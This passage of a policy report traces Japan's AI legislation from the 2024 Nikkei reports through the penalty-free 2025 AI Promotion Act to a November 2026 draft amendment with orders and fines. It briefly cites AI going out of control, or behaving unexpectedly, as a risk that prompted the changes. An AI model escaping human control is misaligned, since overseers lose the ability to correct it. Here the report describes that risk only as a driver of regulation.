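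Digital Watch restored one hedge, writing that the rules "may include" penalties. But it called the newspaper "Nikkei Business Daily", apparently mistaking Reuters' description, "the Nikkei business daily", for a title. It also repeated Reuters' phrase "Microsoft-backed OpenAI". Both details suggest that it worked from the Reuters report without seeing Nikkei's article. Hi-Network's *Japan joins global AI regulation race with comprehensive 2024 legislative push* (2024) copied the Digital Watch text on 18 February. The Indonesian site VOI garbled the same lines in *The Japanese Ruling Party Will Propose Generative AI Technology Regulations In 2024*, which gave OpenAI as the name of an AI model. A reader who found all of these in a search might have counted one source for the coming law as five.

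Retellings of the May story left out different details. Bloomberg kept the tentative wording ("considering", "could", "possibility") and added its own warning about attribution, but did not mention the doubts inside government or the missing definition of a large developer. PYMNTS included the doubts but omitted the warning. It also said Japan was following the United States and the EU, which had "already implemented similar measures", although in early May 2024 the EU AI Act was not yet in force and the United States had no comparable law.

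Digital Watch made a firmer claim about the government's intentions. Its article *Japan considers legally binding regulations for large-scale AI systems to tackle disinformation* said that the government "now recognises the need for penal regulations", one sentence after describing the same rules as under consideration. Digital Watch may not have relied on Nikkei for this. A bill followed in 2025, the year Nikkei had given, but it imposed no direct penalties, as Clifford Chance's client briefing *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025) explained.

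## Mid-2024 to 2025: the AI Promotion Act, a law without penalties

Nikkei reported that the government was considering fines for large AI developers, but the bill that the cabinet sent to parliament ten months later had no fines. Most of the public reasoning for leaving them out comes from a study group that the government set up under the AI Strategy Council in July 2024 to consider whether Japan needed an AI law.

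### The study group's case against penalties

Yutaka Matsuo, the council's chairman, also led the study group, with Akiko Murakami of the AI Safety Institute as deputy. The 14 members included academics, lawyers, a consumer advocate and people from Fujitsu, NTT and the business federation Keidanren. Two of the members, Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, had helped write the February 2024 draft, which included criminal penalties.

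The group first met on 2 August 2024 and then heard 15 outside speakers over three sessions. Google, Microsoft and Meta appeared on the same day in September. At its next meeting, on 26 December, the group released a draft report. The public could comment until 23 January, according to Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a newsletter by a lawyer who belonged to the group. The final version, *中間とりまとめ* ("Interim report", 2025), came out on 4 February.

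The group saw that penalties would let the authorities force companies to comply, but it thought lawmakers would need time to define exactly what was illegal, and that strict rules could hold the industry back. Guidelines are quicker to change, but they depend on companies choosing to follow them. The group settled on a compromise, a law that states duties but sets no penalties for neglecting them. It argued that a legal duty by itself has some effect on companies, including foreign ones, but gave no example.

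The group also worried that, because Japanese companies take legal compliance seriously, a new rule might make them hold back even research and products it did not prohibit. It therefore wanted to limit regulation to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily.

Existing law was another reason for restraint. The group listed 14 kinds of risk and any main laws that already applied to them. Ordinary criminal law, for instance, had covered a case in which someone used generative AI to write a computer virus. The only risk without a listed law was that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match humans across many tasks. The group left new risks of this sort for later and recommended legislation mainly to strengthen coordination within government and to let officials ask companies at home and abroad for information.

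### The figures behind the bill

The government made its case for a law in the Cabinet Office's one-page outline of the AI bill. Japan ranked 12th in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States, according to Stanford's AI Index. The outline also compared Japan with other countries on how much people used AI and how much they trusted the rules.

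| Measure | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use it at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The first two rows come from a communications ministry survey and the last two from a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG. Japan looks unusually keen on regulation in the last row partly because of the choice of countries. KPMG surveyed 17, and the interim report puts Japan's 77 per cent in the middle of the range. Japan's 13 per cent was the lowest of the 17.

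These numbers are better evidence that Japan was behind than that the government's remedy would work. The government reasoned that people would use AI more if they trusted it, but someone who distrusts the current rules may want more than a law that relies on cooperation. The interim report also includes a survey of 4,000 people in which the most common request, made by 66 per cent, was for the government to strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI.

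Meanwhile, American policy was moving away from regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered a review of the measures taken under it. The revocation undercut the volunteers' argument a year earlier that the United States was moving towards hard law. It does not explain the study group's choice, since the group had released its draft before Trump took office, though after he won the election.

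The EU's main retreat from strict AI rules came after Japan had passed its own law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, to December 2027. ARC Watching's *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026), a commentary from the chemical company Asahi Kasei's research arm, describes the proposal as a concession to big technology companies and the American government.

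### What the Act requires

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025. The lower house passed it on 24 April, according to Baker McKenzie, and the upper house followed on 28 May. Yeni Şafak's *Japan passes AI law targeting misuse risks* (2025), citing the news agency Jiji, reported that some opposition lawmakers voted for the bill with the governing coalition. Parts of the Act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the law.

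Most of the Act's 28 articles concern the government. The prime minister chairs a new AI Strategic Headquarters, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopts. The headquarters can request documents from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can only ask private companies for cooperation, and only when it finds this "particularly necessary", in the official English translation.

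Under Article 7, any business that uses AI, or intends to, "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The wording is stronger than for universities and ordinary citizens, who need only "endeavor" to cooperate. Taylor Wessing (2025) calls cooperation the sole obligation on businesses, and says it includes following guidelines and taking part in government surveys. Clifford Chance read the bill as requiring no more than reasonable efforts. Under the same article, companies should also try to become more efficient by actively using AI.

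The February 2024 draft would have given a few designated developers seven fairly specific duties. The Act instead gives almost everyone the same single, vague duty, including both OpenAI and small businesses that use a chatbot.

Two other articles matter for safety. Under Article 13, the government draws up guidelines in line with international norms, for which the study group had the Hiroshima principles in mind. Under Article 16, it studies how people develop and use AI, analyses cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures".

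### An attack on a water plant under the Act

Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases its model without fixing the problem, and an attacker uses it to shut down the pumps at a Japanese water plant. The Act does not require the developer to report the incident, so officials may first hear about it from the plant or the police.

Officials can open an inquiry under Article 16 and ask the developer for its test results and its records of what the attacker typed. Article 7 obliges the developer to cooperate, but if it refuses, the Act does not authorize officials to enter its offices or fine it.

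If the developer does hand over the records, the government can advise it to strengthen its safeguards or take the model offline. It can also warn other developers about the same weakness. No developer has to follow the advice.

The government's strongest remaining option is publicity. The study group wanted it to find the cause of serious incidents and tell the public what it learned. Officials could warn other water companies about the model, and might name its developer. The Act would not let them order the model off the Japanese market, a power the European Commission has in the EU. The police could still pursue the attacker under existing laws on computer viruses and unauthorised access.

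### Nikkei on naming offenders

In March 2025, the law firm Clifford Chance relayed Nikkei's reporting that the government would gain the power under the bill to publish the names of AI developers and users that had significantly infringed citizens' rights. The firm noted that other outlets had reported this too. It also relayed Nikkei's report that the government would set criteria for taking action against businesses once the law was in effect.

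The Act has no article on naming companies. The power to name them would have to come from Article 16, either as one of the "other necessary measures" or as information for "other people", a phrase broad enough to include the public. This reading is reasonable and fits the study group's wish to inform the public after serious incidents, but a company that objected to being named could argue that parliament never clearly authorised it. It is unclear from a law firm's one-sentence paraphrase whether Nikkei explained this. Yeni Şafak, relying on Jiji, also reported that the law allowed naming, so officials may have been describing the bill this way.

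Nikkei's second point is harder to judge. The headquarters adopted guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. One Asia Lawyers' *日本のAI法制* (2026), a law firm newsletter, describes these and the older AI Guidelines for Business as practical rules of conduct that fill the gaps in the Act. Companies can learn from them how to behave, but Nikkei's forecast was about something slightly different, the point at which the government would act against a company that behaved badly.

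### Arguments over the light approach

The study group's point about over-compliance is probably the best argument for leaving out penalties, but it applies mainly to Japanese companies. If they follow guidelines anyway, penalties would matter most for companies that do not. The group observed that foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. Those companies may worry less than Fujitsu would about losing a Japanese ministry's goodwill. Supporters of the light approach can reply that foreign companies are also the hardest to punish, so a fine might do little except burden their Japanese competitors.

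A law without penalties is not necessarily more predictable. The study group wanted any regulation to draw a clear line between what companies may and may not do. Clifford Chance found the bill's language so abstract that it was unclear how far officials could go. Some companies might prefer a precise duty backed by a fine over an open-ended power to take "necessary measures". Still, the most severe consequence for a company under the Act itself is damage to its reputation.

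The most damaging evidence against the light approach came from the government's own review. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group recorded that some businesses had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), an article in Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a small Japanese online outlet. The working group did not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so the refusals may have concerned minor matters. But the Act depends on cooperation, and within about 18 months of its passage some companies were withholding it. A narrow fix would be to make answers to official questions compulsory and leave everything else voluntary.

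AI companies disagreed about how much further to go. On 11 November the working group heard from six of them. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers that would require incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted its reports under the Hiroshima process to count towards any legal duty, which would reduce the work for a company that already files them.

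Google asked the government to avoid rigid rules and any duties before release. It wanted incident reporting limited to events such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. In the water-plant case, this would mean no legal duty to act when tests revealed the danger a month before release, even though a fix would do the most good then. Google did argue that safety standards should apply to companies of any size or nationality. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, similarly argued that if foreign services escaped the rules, the costs would fall on companies in Japan.

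### The 2026 draft amendment

The governing party had been moving back towards binding rules for some months. Its AI White Paper 2.0 of May 2026 proposed combining soft and hard law, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). In July the cabinet promised in its second basic plan to review AI legislation continually. The working group began meeting on 28 October. Two weeks later it had a first draft with a duty to ensure safety, reports to the government, and orders backed by penalties, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

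The outline of 18 November kept much of the thinking behind the 2025 Act. The working group still considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development or use in themselves. It proposed "indirect" penalties for companies that ignore the government's demands. Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains that failing to take safety measures would not immediately lead to punishment.

The duties would apply to providers of AI capable of playing a central part in serious harm, if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. The harms include cyberattacks, major disruption from AI that behaves unexpectedly, and terrorism using chemical, biological or nuclear materials. The disruption category is close to the one risk that the study group had found no existing law to cover. The working group did not set a performance threshold, and it was wary of imposing the same duties on companies that only build someone else's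 model into their products.

On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The longer version in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) adds that companies would have to report serious incidents. The government could also issue recommendations and orders, and punish companies that disobeyed the orders. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, addressed the working group that day. He had spoken at the launch of Nikkei's AI consortium in 2023 as an LDP policymaker. IT Home's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news agency Kyodo, lists AI going out of control among the threats that prompted the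 plan.

The Jiji reports give no amounts. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, puts the maximum fine at ¥100 million (about $628,000) and the maximum prison term at one year. It also reports that officials could inspect companies' premises, that false reports would be punishable, and that the government could publicly name companies that ignored its recommendations or orders. An explicit power to name companies would settle the question Article 16 leaves open. These details come from a single article on a small site and need firmer confirmation.

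| | February 2024 draft | 2025 Act | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Designated developers of foundation models | Any business that uses AI | Providers of highly capable AI with enough use in Japan |
| Reports to government | Regular reports; more on demand after a serious incident | No specific duty | Serious incidents |
| Inspections | Yes | No | Yes, according to Faisal |
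| Binding orders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalties | Financial and criminal; amounts undecided | None | Up to ¥100 million or a year in prison, according to Faisal |

The 2026 plan looks more like the volunteers' draft than the Act it would amend. In the water-plant case, the developer would have to report the attack and could be ordered to fix the model. If it had neglected safety beforehand but then obeyed every order, it would apparently pay no fine. A fine of ¥100 million would be small for a leading AI company and far below the EU's ceiling, so the plan would have to rely more on orders, publicity and the threat of prison. According to Faisal, the government aims to submit the bill to the ordinary session of parliament in 2027, which usually opens in mid-January.
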